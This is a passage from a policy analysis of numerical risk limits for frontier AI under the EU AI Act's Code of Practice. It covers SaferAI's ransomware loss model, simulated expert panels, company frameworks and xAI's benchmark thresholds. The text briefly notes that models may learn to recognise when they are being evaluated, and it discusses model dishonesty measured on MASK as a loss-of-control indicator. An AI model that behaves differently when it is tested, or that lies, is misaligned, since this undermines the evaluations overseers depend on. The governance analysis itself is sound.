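A company that releases a powerful model accepts some risk on behalf of people who had no say in the decision. Koessler and colleagues imagine a model whose release makes it 0.01% more likely that someone acquires a biological weapon with its help. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide whether such a risk is acceptable, but they encourage companies to experiment with thresholds in the meantime.

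A numerical limit is hard to dispute in principle, but regulators have no agreed way of choosing the number. Some look at the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving, and a few weigh costs against benefits, but most seem to copy another industry or country. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the limits that Koessler and colleagues cite range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year.

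Limits copied from other industries may also suit AI badly, because AI's benefits could be unlike those of any other industry. When maritime regulators tried to compare risk and benefit systematically, they borrowed an acceptable ratio from aviation and used company revenue to measure the benefit. An AI company's revenue would leave out much of the value of scientific discoveries that other people make with its model.

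The difficulty of choosing a number shows that it would be a political choice with a very wide range of defensible answers, and it is not obvious that the thirteen experts who wrote the Code were entitled to make it. That is not a reason to leave the choice to companies, which face the same difficulty and settle it implicitly whenever they release a model.

A voluntary code may also lack the legal authority to set a limit that the AI Act does not. One argument for allowing such a limit is that companies choose whether to sign. Koessler and colleagues also suggested, before the Act took effect, that risk thresholds could ensure that a code's measures are proportionate to the risks, as called for in Article 56. However, Article 55 requires providers to mitigate risks without specifying how far, and a code that explains how to meet this duty arguably can't make it stricter. The Code is also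 a benchmark for companies that refuse to sign, so a limit in it would affect them too. Palumbo's objection to delegating political choices would apply at least as strongly to outside experts as to the Commission.

The Act's wording doesn't settle whether the Code can impose a numerical limit. A requirement to estimate risk in numbers would have a stronger legal basis than a limit, since it only specifies how to carry out an assessment that Article 55 already requires.

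### From a scenario to a yearly loss

SaferAI's cyber study of December 2025 is the most detailed published attempt to quantify the risk of AI misuse. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack, ranging from the diversion of a company's invoice payments by an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000 to espionage by the most capable hacking organisations. Using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, they divided each attack into steps such as getting into a network, gaining administrator rights and copying data out. Since an attack fails if any necessary step fails, they estimated the chance that each step would succeed given that the previous one had, and multiplied the chances together.

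Their most fully documented scenario is a criminal group of about ten people that attacks small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Before AI enters the picture, the calculation is roughly

10 groups × 200 attempts each × 6.4% success × $0.8 million per success ≈ $102 million a year

The figure of 200 attempts shows how much judgment goes into such a model. The researchers estimated 150 from how much work ten people can do, 350 from records of past successes, and 400 from a guess about how often a gang needs a payout to stay motivated. They settled on 200, giving most weight to the first method, with a plausible range of 75 to 500. Critics might find this reasoning weak, but they can at least see which assumption to dispute.

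The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. To estimate the effect of AI, the nine considered ten quantities in the ransomware scenario, such as the number of groups and the chance of getting into a network. They estimated each quantity once for each of five increasingly difficult benchmark tasks, assuming that attackers had an AI that could solve that task. Each expert therefore gave 50 estimates, each with a highest and lowest plausible value and a written reason. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and gave a second round of estimates.

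This process takes weeks or months, so the human experts covered only one scenario. For the other eight, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate experts, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper that grew out of an expert workshop, points out that it is somewhat circular to ask a language model how dangerous language models are. This becomes more worrying if models learn to recognise when someone is evaluating them.

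The best AI systems of October 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios and appeared to reduce them in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the apparent reductions partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly to a statistical effect. The simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original data, which cut off the most expensive outcomes and lowered the average. This artefact could have helped a company pass a test that required it to show that its model added little risk.

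The simulated experts' results for ransomware against smaller companies, again with the AI of October 2025, show how wide the uncertainty is:

| Quantity | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| Attempts per group per year | 71 | 215 | 588 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Total yearly loss | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |

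The top of the range for the yearly loss is about 200 times the bottom. If a regulator had limited losses in this scenario to $500 million a year, the most likely value would be well below the limit, but the 95th percentile would be more than three times the limit. The regulator would therefore have to specify which point in the range must fall below the limit, and that choice would matter far more than whether the limit was $300 million or $500 million.

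These estimates are already out of date, because by July 2026 the best systems were close to completing all the tasks in Cybench, one of the study's two benchmarks. In the study's model of an AI that can complete all the tasks in both, the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion, with a most likely value of $196 million.

The totals include attacks that would happen without AI, and they are calculated as if criminals could use the model without restrictions. To judge a real release, a company would have to subtract the attacks that would happen anyway and account for its safeguards. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, has described a way to account for safeguards, in which a developer tests them separately, combines the results, and feeds those into a model of how far the safeguards deter real misuse. Murray and colleagues also left out improvements in defence and entirely new kinds of attack,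 and they did not model rare, extreme losses separately. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage.

### How accurate such estimates are

At GovAI, where Koessler's team worked, Halstead and Righetti (2026) used a simpler model in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* to study malware that spreads by itself and destroys data. They estimated that two examples from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost about $1 billion and $10 billion. They concluded that the main obstacle to such an attack is writing an exploit that can break into widely used software without the victim doing anything.

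In a survey, cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) estimated what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write such an exploit within three months. Between 17 and 21 people answered each round. The resulting model implied that expected damage from the first major worm would rise by roughly $1–10 billion a year, assuming developers released the AI openly with no safeguards.

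Halstead and Righetti, the typical expert and the typical superforecaster agreed on the order of magnitude, although respondents disagreed strongly about how willing states would be to launch a worm and how capable mid-level hackers are. The agreement is encouraging, but the estimates were not independent because the respondents had read an earlier version of the report. Halstead and Righetti treat their figures as order-of-magnitude guides.

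One of their forecasts has already been partly tested. The median expert expected AI to provide this level of help in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. After the survey, Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which was much better at writing exploits, and the authors now call both dates conservative. They did not think AI had met their exact condition, because Anthropic had not released a version without strong safeguards. This is a reason not to rely on forecasts of when a capability will arrive. It has less bearing on the damage estimates, which assume that the capability already exists. A company can test a finished model for that capability directly.

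*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested panels of simulated experts like SaferAI's more systematically. Nobody can observe the true risk, so the panels instead estimated a known result, an AI system's score on a hacking benchmark, given the scores of other systems. Estimates from the two most advanced models tested were close to the real scores, with a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 and an average error of about 5 percentage points.

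The panels were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. A cautious company would probably compare the top of its range with the numerical limit, but that precaution fails if the range is too narrow. The correlation also became weak or negative when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, so a panel might struggle with a new model about which little is known.

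Human experts are not an obviously better benchmark. In an earlier SaferAI study, two human panels estimated the chance that criminals with AI help would succeed in developing malware, and their answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. One simulated panel was only 5 points from the first human panel. Specialists in AI risk may also lean towards high estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, cautions that subject specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

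Good performance on benchmark scores doesn't show that anyone can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues more generally that forecasters who do well on short, well-defined questions may do badly on long-term, vague ones, and that nobody can score predictions of a one-time event that hasn't happened. The 22 experts at the *Open Problems* workshop left this difficulty unresolved. Nobody can validate a risk model without comparing it with the outcomes it is meant to prevent.

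Researchers can at least check parts of a risk model. For example, they can give novice hackers access to an AI system, measure how much better they perform, and compare the result with the experts' estimate for that part. But comparing with a world without AI will become harder as criminals use AI routinely, because nobody can observe what they would have done without it.

Experts may estimate a risk more accurately if they break it into steps. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites older research that supports this, but its authors are unsure whether the benefit remains when a model recombines the estimates. Small errors in the same direction also compound quickly. If an attack requires ten steps and experts give each a 50% chance of success when the true chance is 60%, they will estimate a 0.1% chance that the attack succeeds when the real chance is about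 0.6%.

Such errors are likely to be in the same direction, because an AI that is good at one step of an attack is often good at others. According to *Open Problems*, most current risk models nevertheless treat their inputs as independent. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network of linked probabilities that represents such connections and includes defences. This approach needs many more estimates as the network grows, and in its standard form it can't represent attackers and defenders repeatedly adapting to each other.

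Even with perfect inputs, a risk model would be a seriously limited test of compliance. It covers only the scenarios that someone thought to include, so its total is closer to a minimum than to a best guess. Testing compliance requires a figure that the real risk is unlikely to exceed. A company whose estimate is below the limit has therefore shown only that the risk from the scenarios it modelled is below the limit.

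### False precision

A common objection is that numbers make guesswork look like measurement. This is a real danger, and adding detail can make it worse. Participants in the *Open Problems* workshop doubted that complicated models were worthwhile with such sparse data, because the results could depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions.

Supporters of numerical estimates respond by citing the history of nuclear power. When the US government began its first large study of reactor accidents, an adviser asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Critics attacked the study when it came out in 1975, and four years later the nuclear regulator rejected some of its findings. But *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argues that the study made safety claims possible to audit, because reviewers could criticise particular data and assumptions.

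The analogy is imperfect, since engineers can list most of the ways a reactor's parts might fail. The answer to the false-precision objection is still good for estimates that include their range and reasoning. A company that rates a cyber risk as "moderate" lacks the same data as one that estimates $9 million to $1.75 billion, but only the second shows how little it knows. The answer is weaker for a limit, because an official who must approve or block a model has to turn a wide range into a yes or a no, which implies more precision than the estimate has.

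### Risks without precedent and harms to rights

Cybercrime is the easiest of the Code's four specified risks to quantify, because it happens every day, criminals and victims leave some records, and researchers share a detailed catalogue of the steps in an attack. *Open Problems* finds no equivalent catalogue for the other three: harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Hugging Face had made a similar complaint about the third draft, arguing that only cyber offence was ready for measurable tiers.

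SaferAI's own method is less reliable for kinds of attack that have never happened. The baseline number of attackers and attempts is then zero, so experts have to invent values instead of adjusting known ones. Murray and colleagues say that entirely new threats would require a different approach.

Because a loss-of-control disaster has no precedent, limiting its probability to one in a million per year would currently be mostly symbolic. Two companies could produce estimates a thousand times apart, and no evidence would show which was right. The lack of precedent also undermines verbal ratings such as "unlikely", so it doesn't justify going back to them. A broad numerical estimate could still be useful if producing it required the company to explain what it thinks would have to go wrong.

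Some harms to rights are easier to measure than the chance of a pandemic. An auditor can submit thousands of matched job applications to a system and count how often it rejects men and women with the same qualifications. But the auditor can't easily put the result on the same scale as deaths or financial losses. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a related difficulty, that people may find it easier to imagine levels of severity for security harms than for gradual social change.

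Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators might begin with harms that are easy to measure, but they warn against neglecting discrimination and disinformation, which first need suitable metrics. They also acknowledge that risk thresholds fit most naturally with an ethics of total harm and benefit. Regulators can partly correct for this by setting stricter limits in some places, as with US oil and gas facilities near schools, hospitals and prisons. But many people think a company may not trade someone's rights against benefits to others, and a stricter limit does not resolve that objection.

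The practical worry is that companies will focus on the risks that are expressed as numbers. That is a good reason to keep separate rules for discrimination and other harms to rights, but not to refuse numerical estimates of cyber risk.

### Whether a number constrains a company

A limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide in hindsight that a risk was acceptable. It can also require the company to act on its risk estimates instead of just recording them, and it leaves the company free to find the cheapest effective safeguards.

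Most of the benefits of a numerical limit come from committing in advance, which the Code already requires. The fair comparison is therefore between a numerical limit and a measurable capability tier. The numerical limit looks weaker because outsiders can observe a capability test but have to trust a risk estimate.

Koessler and colleagues recognise that a numerical limit would tempt companies to adjust their risk estimates rather than the limit itself. SaferAI's ransomware model shows how easy this would be. Its notes contain reasons for both 150 and 400 attempts per group, and choosing the lower figure would cut the estimated loss by more than half. If three inputs had similarly wide ranges and a company always chose the low end, its estimate would fall about 19-fold. Each choice would look reasonable, and the resulting estimate would have what Koessler and colleagues call an "added veneer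 of plausibility".

They propose including outside assessors and having different people estimate different stages of a biological attack, so that nobody would know which answer would bring the total below the limit. They also suggest that regulators could check the estimates or make their own. This would require a lot of expertise, and neither companies nor governments have all the information. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and about weaknesses in society's defences.

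Some participants in the *Open Problems* workshop wanted developers to build the basic risk model and independent evaluators to challenge it. An evaluator should not also sell services to the developer whose model it audits. But under the Code, the AI Office may receive a company's reasoning only on the day of release, which would leave no time for such a challenge before release.

A company can manipulate a verbal risk rating even more easily than a numerical estimate, because a verbal rating has no inputs to inspect. Numbers therefore constrain a company more than words do when outsiders can see the calculation. If the company reveals only the final figure, a number may be worse than an honest admission of uncertainty.

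### Whether a common number makes companies comparable

Under the final Code, two companies can assess identical models and reach opposite decisions because they accept different amounts of risk. A common limit would remove that source of disagreement, but companies could still estimate the risk differently, just as the two human panels differed by 16.6 points on the same questions.

Companies would also have to agree on which risks the limit covers. US regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers during a rocket launch, then replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million. The overall strictness barely changed, because the regulators raised the number when they widened its scope. If one AI company applied a limit to cyber risk as a whole and another applied the same limit separately to each of SaferAI's nine scenarios, the second could accept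 up to nine times as much risk.

The time period a limit covers matters. A limit on harm within 12 months would fit a company's business cycle but could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. Each company could also excuse a release by saying its competitors were about to offer something similar, unless the rule specified whether to count their future models.

A shared method would solve part of this. *Open Problems* recommends using several risk models side by side, as climate scientists do, and learning from where their results differ. Two models might produce very different estimates of yearly losses but both show that one safeguard reduces them more than another. That would help the AI Office compare safeguards, but not determine which company was below a limit. A central body could combine the models, but companies and governments would have strong reasons to push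 it towards reassuring conclusions.

Numerical estimates can also express different risks in the same units, such as expected deaths, so that a company doesn't spend heavily on one risk while neglecting a larger one. Koessler and colleagues concede that this benefit comes from the estimates and doesn't require a limit.

### A number that informs the decision

Koessler and colleagues, including Anderljung, who later helped draft the Code as a vice-chair, take a middle position. They mainly recommend using a risk threshold indirectly, to help a company set the capability thresholds that then guide its decisions. Capability tests are more reliable than risk estimates, but they can't show whether the company has set its capability thresholds at the right level.

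In their view, until estimates improve, the number should inform decisions but not determine them. A company that exceeded it might have to carry out more thorough tests or notify its board or a regulator, either of which could have a veto. The final Code has a similar structure but never requires companies to state an acceptable level of risk as a number.

The middle position has a weakness. Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that its own estimate suggests is too lenient, if it had good reasons to distrust the estimate. At present, it would nearly always have such reasons. The version with procedural consequences is more robust, because a regulator can demand notification and further tests without proving that the estimate is right. A false alarm then means some delay and expense for the company rather than the loss of a product.

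The objections to a regulator-set limit that automatically blocks a release still hold, mainly because risk estimates are too uncertain and incomplete. The best-documented estimate, for one kind of cybercrime, spans a factor of 200 and covers only the dangers its authors thought of. Most other risks have no comparable estimate. Better data could change this for cyber risk well before it does for pandemics or loss of control.

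Requiring companies to estimate risk numerically is justified, at least for cyber risk, if they may give broad ranges and must show the AI Office their inputs. This would go further than the Code, which accepts a word such as "moderate". The case is weaker for risks without precedent, where a rough order of magnitude with a full explanation is probably the most that a regulator could usefully demand. The argument for requiring neither a limit nor an estimate is unconvincing because verbal ratings are no more accurate than numerical estimates. They rest on the same evidence and are harder to check.

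The first claim also holds even if the others fail. The difficulty of measuring risk does not entitle companies to decide how much of it the public should bear. Until risk estimates improve, a public body could make that decision by setting limits on capabilities or by choosing a number that triggers closer scrutiny.

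## The risk limits that providers have set under the Code

The Code lets each provider choose how much risk to accept, so its effect on risk limits depends on which providers signed it and what limits they then set. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, plus xAI, which had signed only the safety and security chapter. Kroet (2025) had reported 26 signatories for Euronews on 1 August 2025, and the Commission's list includes no explanation for the difference.

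Most of these signatures have little bearing on risk limits. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to companies whose models pose systemic risk, and smaller signatories such as Pleias, a French start-up, or Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company, probably have no such model. The most relevant signatories are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta had declined to sign the Code and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta was still not on the list of signatories 13 months later. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai and the chipmaker NVIDIA are not on it either.

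### Voluntary policies and EU Frameworks

Signatories send their full Frameworks to the AI Office but don't have to publish them, so outsiders mostly rely on other documents. Many companies already had a public safety policy because they had promised one at the 2024 Seoul summit. Some now keep a separate document for regulators alongside their own policy.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the public summary of its EU Framework and also serves as its framework under California's law on frontier AI. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) still calls its older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet regulatory requirements, and describes its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

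Mistral AI made the Seoul promise and signed the Code, but it had not published a safety policy when SaferAI's researchers assessed the industry. It may still have given the AI Office a thorough policy.

Most published criticism of the companies' risk limits is about their voluntary policies. A gap in one of these policies doesn't prove that the company has broken the Code, because the confidential Framework may fill it.

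### A specimen Framework

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, has drafted a Framework for an imaginary company, based mainly on the Safety and Security chapter. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what an organisation with no product to sell thought the chapter called for.

The company's cyber tier begins when a model succeeds half of the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must protect it against theft by most malicious attackers. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of anyone who wants to use its advanced cyber abilities. A tester can measure whether a model has reached the tier, but neither the success rate nor the task length sets a limit on harm.

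The template gives much less detail on how likely harm is allowed to be. METR points out that the Code requires companies to have some way of deciding whether overall risk is acceptable but doesn't prescribe one. It then lists examples that a company could adapt, so a numerical tolerance is optional. One example is the limit from SaferAI's framework of a 10% chance per year that someone damages critical infrastructure with a model's help. The company also estimates the probability and severity of harm from each risk, in either numbers or words. The template includes blanks for percentages in the forecast of when the company's models will reach a higher tier.

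METR left the tier for harmful manipulation blank. It also warned that the safeguards it listed might not be enough for their tiers, and that benchmark scores do not translate clearly into real-world harm.

### OpenAI's acceptable levels

The *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the chapter's structure closely. OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if, among other things, a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. This threshold is far lower than the thousands of deaths in the company's Preparedness Framework. It determines how severe a potential harm must be for OpenAI to examine it, but sets no limit on how probable that harm may be.

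OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from three of the four risks the Code specifies, all except manipulation. It publishes none of the estimates, so a reader can't tell whether they are numbers or phrases like "unlikely". It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", but the summary doesn't define those levels.

In practice, OpenAI relies on capability tiers to set its risk limits. In cyber offence, for example, a model reaches the second of three tiers if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and the third if it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many hardened critical systems without human help. OpenAI writes that this system "seeks to quantify model capabilities", although the published tiers contain no figures. Its staff run tests with performance levels fixed in advance,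 then make "a holistic judgment" from all the evidence. They have sometimes treated a model as having reached a tier when they could not rule it out, which is a sensible safety margin.

OpenAI's second tier for biological and chemical weapons covers models that give novices meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. Because that baseline is fixed, OpenAI can't make each new model look harmless by comparing it with the last one.

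The obvious gap in OpenAI's summary is manipulation, for which it sets no measurable tiers even though the Code requires them. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release suits these risks better than testing beforehand. That may be right for safety, and METR's blank space suggests that others also find the tier hard to write. But unless the confidential Framework contains a tier for manipulation, OpenAI seems to fall short of Measure 4.1.

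### Anthropic's change of mind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". The company did not state those levels as numbers, but its commitment did not depend on what competitors did.

Anthropic has since withdrawn that promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, says that overall risk depends on all the leading developers. It argues that if a careful company paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone.

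Anthropic's thresholds are still mostly in words. One covers models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The threshold for AI research uses the most numbers. A model reaches it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automation. These thresholds measure capability and speed, and nobody could use them to work out how likely a catastrophe is.

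Anthropic's argument about competitors has some force, since one company can't control the total risk. But it also makes a company's own limit much less useful, because the company can nearly always cite a rival about to release something similar as a reason to proceed. The previous version already contained a milder form of this exception, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor had developed the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection.

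In its policy, Anthropic argues that third parties should govern all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate, ideally under national regulation. It concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". SaferAI gives a similar reason for wanting regulators to set the risk tolerance, although Anthropic asks for outsiders to judge safety arguments rather than set a numerical limit.

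The EU Framework has to satisfy Measure 4.2, which, unlike the voluntary policy, contains no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic could therefore consider a release justified under its voluntary policy and still have to hold the model back in the EU. Anthropic says that the EU Framework uses capability tiers and covers all four of the Code's specified risks, including cyber offence and manipulation, for which the voluntary policy has no thresholds.

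### SaferAI's scores

The most detailed comparison of the companies is SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), published in December 2025 and revised in March 2026. It grades the published policies of 12 developers on 65 criteria under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance.

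For each criterion, a company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A policy that never mentions the subject gets 0, and one with partial, sparse information gets 25. Phrases such as "we may consider" earn less than "we will". Two researchers did the first round of scoring and two more checked it for consistency. They looked only at the policies, so a company gets no credit for good work it hasn't promised in writing but does get credit for promises it doesn't keep.

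| Developer | Signed the Safety and Security chapter? | Overall score | Score for setting a risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | Below 10% |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | 16% |
| G42 | No | 24% | Below 10% |
| Meta | No | 21% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes (Google) | 20% | Below 10% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 18% | Below 10% |
| Amazon | Yes | 18% | Below 10% |
| xAI | Yes | 16% | 13% |
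| NVIDIA | No | 16% | Below 10% |
| Magic | No | 11% | Below 10% |
| Naver | No | 10% | Below 10% |
| Cohere | Yes | 8% | Below 10% |

The median overall score is 18%, and no company reaches 25% for setting a risk tolerance. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, scored highest on this because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent for each type of risk, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. The small difference between the median overall scores of the seven signatories (18%) and the five other companies (16%) isn't a fair test of the Code, because the policies were mostly responses to the Seoul promise.

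The scores for risk tolerance are low partly because SaferAI graded companies on two criteria that the Code does not require them to meet. The first was expressing the tolerance as probability multiplied by severity, on which no company scored above 10%. The second was seeking public or expert input on the tolerance and justifying departures from the norms of other industries, on which nearly every company scored zero. Companies did better at describing a tolerance in words, for which eight of the 12 scored at least 25%.

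SaferAI gave Google DeepMind only 10% even for describing its risk limits in words. The company's September 2025 policy refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms. The company also declines to attach acceptance criteria to its thresholds for misaligned models because they are "exploratory". Google has signed the Code, which requires such criteria for loss of control. Unless its EU Framework supplies what the public policy leaves out, Google falls short of the Code as well as SaferAI's standards.

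In a similar case, Cohere excluded radiological and nuclear risks and the risk of models acting autonomously, saying the research was immature. The chapter would not allow these exclusions for a model with systemic risk, but Cohere may not have such a model, so they may not matter in practice.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion. They put it at 51% overall and at 28% for risk analysis and evaluation, the heading that includes risk tolerance. The 28% figure looks too low. OpenAI alone scored 28% under that heading, and Meta did better than OpenAI on risk tolerance and G42 did much better on security thresholds, so combining the best answers should give a higher score. The overall ceiling is the average of the four headings, so it is probably too low as well. A higher ceiling would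 slightly strengthen the researchers' argument that companies could do much better just by copying each other.

### The Future of Life Institute's comparison

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' policies with each of the Code's measures. It found no published policy for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba, although Z.ai has a written rule to notify a regulator if testing shows that a model exceeds its "unacceptable-risk" threshold.

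The institute's summary makes Measure 4.1 sound stricter than it is. According to the summary, signatories will establish "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk" for each risk they identify. Under the Code, however, a capability tier can mark the point where stronger safeguards begin. Someone who read only the summary might conclude that companies with only capability tiers were breaking the rule, when they could comply with a good enough justification.

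Another of FLI's criticisms, which still holds under a strict reading of the Code, is that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explained how it had defined its thresholds, and that Google DeepMind mentioned only an "ongoing analysis" without details. Anthropic wrote that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold for weapons. Signatories must justify their criteria to the AI Office, so the absence of a justification from a public policy is little evidence of non-compliance. But without one, outsiders cannot check whether a threshold is sensible.

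### How far to trust the assessors

Both organisations want stricter limits on AI companies. SaferAI assessed the policies against a risk management framework that it wrote itself, and the researchers disclose that it also helped G42 write the policy that came third. The Future of Life Institute lobbied on the Act and took part in drafting the Code.

This affects the scores more than the underlying facts. A different choice of criteria can easily change how developers rank. AI Lab Watch, another group that rates developers, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead because it counted only written commitments. An overall score of 18% doesn't mean "18% safe" or "18% compliant". Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as aspirational and suggest that future work could adapt them to the Code.

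The finding that no company had stated a maximum probability of harm is much less exposed to bias, because a company could refute it by pointing to one sentence in its policy. SaferAI also published its quotations and reasoning for all 780 scores, which makes mistakes easier to find. OpenAI's later summary, written for a regulator in May 2026, still contains no such figure.

### xAI's numbers

xAI comes closest to being an exception. Its policy of August 2025 sets two numerical limits, which the Future of Life Institute reports as follows:

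- **Biology and chemistry.** The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal test that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.
- **Loss of control.** The model must be dishonest less than 1 time in 2 on MASK, a benchmark of honesty.

Both are measurable and quantitative. A tester can run the questions, count the answers and say whether the model passed, which no one can do with "acceptable risk levels". But neither limits risk, because a model could pass and still cause almost any amount of harm.

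Take a hypothetical model that answers 4% of restricted questions. If a refused user can rephrase the question, and every attempt has an independent 4% chance of working, then the chance of getting an answer within 20 attempts is

1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 56%

and within 75 attempts it is about 95%. Real attempts aren't independent. The model might refuse every wording of one question and always answer another, in which case the danger depends on which question it answers. The test result is 4% either way.

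The limit also doesn't account for how good the answers are. Suppose one model can provide no more information than a school textbook and answers 10% of restricted questions, while another could guide a novice through making a pathogen and answers 4%. The first fails and the second passes, although the second is far more dangerous. A limit on risk would require better safeguards as the model became more capable, as in the earlier example of the criminal groups, but xAI's limit stays at 1 in 20.

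The honesty limit is weaker still. A model could lie in 49 out of 100 tests and pass, and no one has shown how the rate of lying on a benchmark relates to the chance that people lose control of a model. A sudden rise in the rate might be of some use as a warning sign.

In SaferAI's vocabulary, xAI's biology limit looks like a key control indicator, a measure of whether safeguards work. Stelling and colleagues write that no provider specifies a measurable safeguard threshold, such as a minimum refusal rate, but xAI has more or less done so for these questions. The researchers may have classified the figure differently. In any case, the limit would not satisfy Measure 4.1 on its own, because tiers for the four specified risks must describe what a model can do, which a refusal rate does not measure.

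xAI already has some of the pieces of a real risk limit. It defines the misuse it wants to prevent as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. It has also published a five-step account of how someone could use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon, which Stelling and colleagues consider the best example in the industry. To connect these, xAI would need to state a maximum yearly probability for such an event and estimate how often a model that answers 1 question in 20 would get an attacker through all five steps. The institute found no link between the numerical limits and any threat scenario, or between the limits and particular safeguards.

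It is also unclear what happens when a model fails a benchmark. The Future of Life Institute notes that, under xAI's policy, the expected benefits of releasing a model "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". A company may well have good reasons not to let one flawed test decide a release. But Measure 4.2 makes no exception for useful products, so xAI would have to use other evidence to show that the risk was acceptable.

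The policy's history doesn't inspire much confidence either. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds from the final version of August 2025. Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded those thresholds in cyber tests. xAI may have had a technical reason for removing them, but they did not constrain the company.

### The search for a probability

Some companies have moved towards estimating risk but haven't published a limit. NVIDIA, which hasn't signed the Code, scores risks by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability, but Stelling and colleagues found no connection between its scores and specific harm scenarios. Cohere rates likelihood and severity from "low" to "very high". OpenAI estimates probabilities but doesn't publish them. According to the assessment, no company had published probability or severity scores for its risk models.

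Anthropic's Risk Reports are the most likely place to find a published estimate. The company introduced them in February 2026 and publishes one every three to six months. Anthropic says on its website that they "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but its policy commits it only to assessing "the overall level of risk", a commitment that a verbal rating could satisfy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that the reports cover both overall risk and marginal risk, the part that Anthropic's models add. The distinction would matter to a regulator comparing the result with a limit.

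Even a precise probability in a Risk Report would be an estimate rather than a limit. Under the policy, Anthropic should consider whether a model's benefits justify its risks, but neither its capability thresholds nor OpenAI's tiers include a maximum probability of harm. Such a figure could show how much risk Anthropic had accepted for the models it released, but not how much risk would have made it stop.

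## How the EU could still set a numerical limit

The EU has five ways to tighten or replace the limits that providers set for themselves. It can use most of them to press a provider to justify its limit better, but it could use few of them to set the same numerical limit for every provider.

| Route | Could it impose a number? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office guidance | It could recommend one | No known guidance on acceptance criteria |
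| Duty to stay at the state of the art | It could spread numerical methods, but not a common limit | No public sign of this happening |
| Revision of the Code | Yes, for companies that sign the revision | No known review |
| Harmonised standard | Yes in practice, though companies could comply in other ways | No known standard for these duties |
| Enforcement | Possibly, for one company at a time | Questions to providers, with formal investigations possible |

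### Guidance from the AI Office

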